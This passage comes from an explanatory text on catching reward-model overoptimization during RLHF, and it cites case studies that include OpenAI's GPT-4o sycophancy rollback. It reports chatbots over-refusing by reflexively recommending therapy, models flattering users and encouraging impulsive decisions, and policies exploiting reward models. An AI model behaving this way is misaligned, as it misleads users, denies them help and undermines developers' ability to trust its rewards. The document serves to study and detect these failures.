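Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous test, in which people compare responses from snapshots of the policy taken at different points in training, including the start. The reward model's scores predict how often people should prefer the later snapshot. If a later response scores 2 points higher than an earlier one, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. If they prefer such responses only 70% of the time, the true difference is about 0.85 points, and the reward model has more than doubled the size of the improvement.

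In the team's own test, crowdworkers preferred the later snapshots, but not by as much or as little as the reward model predicted would be exact; the size of the improvement differed from its predictions. Much of the mismatch arose because the policy's responses had changed. To correct this, the team collected comparisons of the latest models' responses, added them to the old ones and retrained everything about once a week. To check that the benefit didn't come just from more data, they trained one chatbot on 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and recent models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

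Comparisons with a fixed starting point also avoid the drop in accuracy that can occur simply because good responses are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues give this difficulty as the reason their final reward model was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the early models but only 67% from the latest ones.

An average score can hide a problem that affects only some kinds of behaviour. At an earlier stage, many of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. When the researchers separated the scores, harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the labelled data, while helpfulness scores were in the middle. They concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

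People can also compare the agent with a policy already known to be safe. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to correct hand-written rewards. Their method trains an agent on the current reward, pairs its trajectories with those of the safe policy, and collects a preference between them. If the agent's trajectory earns more reward but the safe policy's is preferred, the method mainly lowers the reward for what the agent did. On a set of tasks known for reward exploitation, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although the preferences were synthetic. The same comparisons could be used to detect problems with a learned reward. The safe policy doesn't have to be good at the task, because if people prefer even a mediocre policy to the agent, something is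 clearly wrong with the agent.

### Whether the warning comes in time

An independent evaluation helps only if someone checks it in time to act on the result. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the two curves developers usually watch, reward and KL divergence, do not show the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. It adds that developers often skip the independent evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

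*EvalStop* (2026) scores the model on an outside test during training and automatically stops the run when the score falls a set number of times in a row, keeping the best checkpoint. The outside test was a better guide to when to stop than the training loss or the reward model's score, and the rule ended only 1.5% of healthy runs early.

Requiring more consecutive falls makes false alarms less likely but delays the alarm. If the model has levelled off and the test scores vary only through random noise, the chance that the latest k + 1 scores are in falling order is 1/(k + 1)!, which is 1 in 6 for two consecutive falls and 1 in 24 for three. The chance of at least one false alarm over a long run is higher. But if the program runs the test after every 5% of training, waiting for three falls means that at least 15% of the training comes after the peak.

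*EvalStop* was tested only on simulated training curves, with failures modelled on Gao and colleagues' results. These curves rise and fall smoothly, so the simulations provide little evidence of how it would handle sudden failures or faults that the outside test doesn't measure.

Another possible signal is the language model's internal activity. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The researchers compared groups of eight responses that exploited a reward model with groups of eight normal ones, and found clear differences in the language model's internal states. They already knew which responses were exploitative, so this doesn't show that they could have used the signal to detect the problem early.

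General ability tests are cheaper and already exist. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, these tests exposed models that had lost much of their ability even though a weak judge preferred them in over 90% of comparisons. But a model can pass tests of knowledge and reasoning and still treat people badly. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), working systems rarely have an evaluator that is both available during monitoring and reliable enough to be treated as the truth.

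### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure at OpenAI shows that a flawed model can pass several checks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

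OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured more agreeable answers.

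Adding a useful signal can reverse a preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 2 points higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points ahead. Neither signal has changed, so testing each one separately would give the same results as before.

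Before the release, the model went through four kinds of checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none for release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model felt slightly off |

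The user trial partly relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward signal used, so it was not a fully independent check. A model trained to earn those ratings should do well in such a trial even if its answers get worse in other ways. The experts' impressions were more independent, but the experts hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against the experts' vague unease. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

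By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This points to another weakness of the trial, because a rating given straight after an answer can't show whether the advice turned out well.

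OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality, among others, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and describe known limitations in its update announcements. A sycophancy test would probably have caught this fault. The commitment to act on testers' impressions is more important for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

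The account is OpenAI's own early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. The thumbs-up signal also came from ratings of single answers, rather than the pairwise comparisons used to train most reward models.

### A later fault traced to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a stranger and less harmful case, in which the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. No test or training curve had given a warning. OpenAI investigated after users complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included.

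The increase didn't look alarming at first. The creatures became more common still after GPT-5.4, and investigators found that most of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This option accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

The investigators then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward came from a model fitted to people's comparisons, but the same test would work on such a model. The test needs no new labels, but someone must first notice which words to look for.

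The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions. Creature mentions in these responses rose by nearly the same proportion during training, although the reward applied only to responses with the instructions. OpenAI thinks training on the models' own answers probably reinforced the habit, and it found many mentions of creatures in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed the mentions of goblins, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress them.
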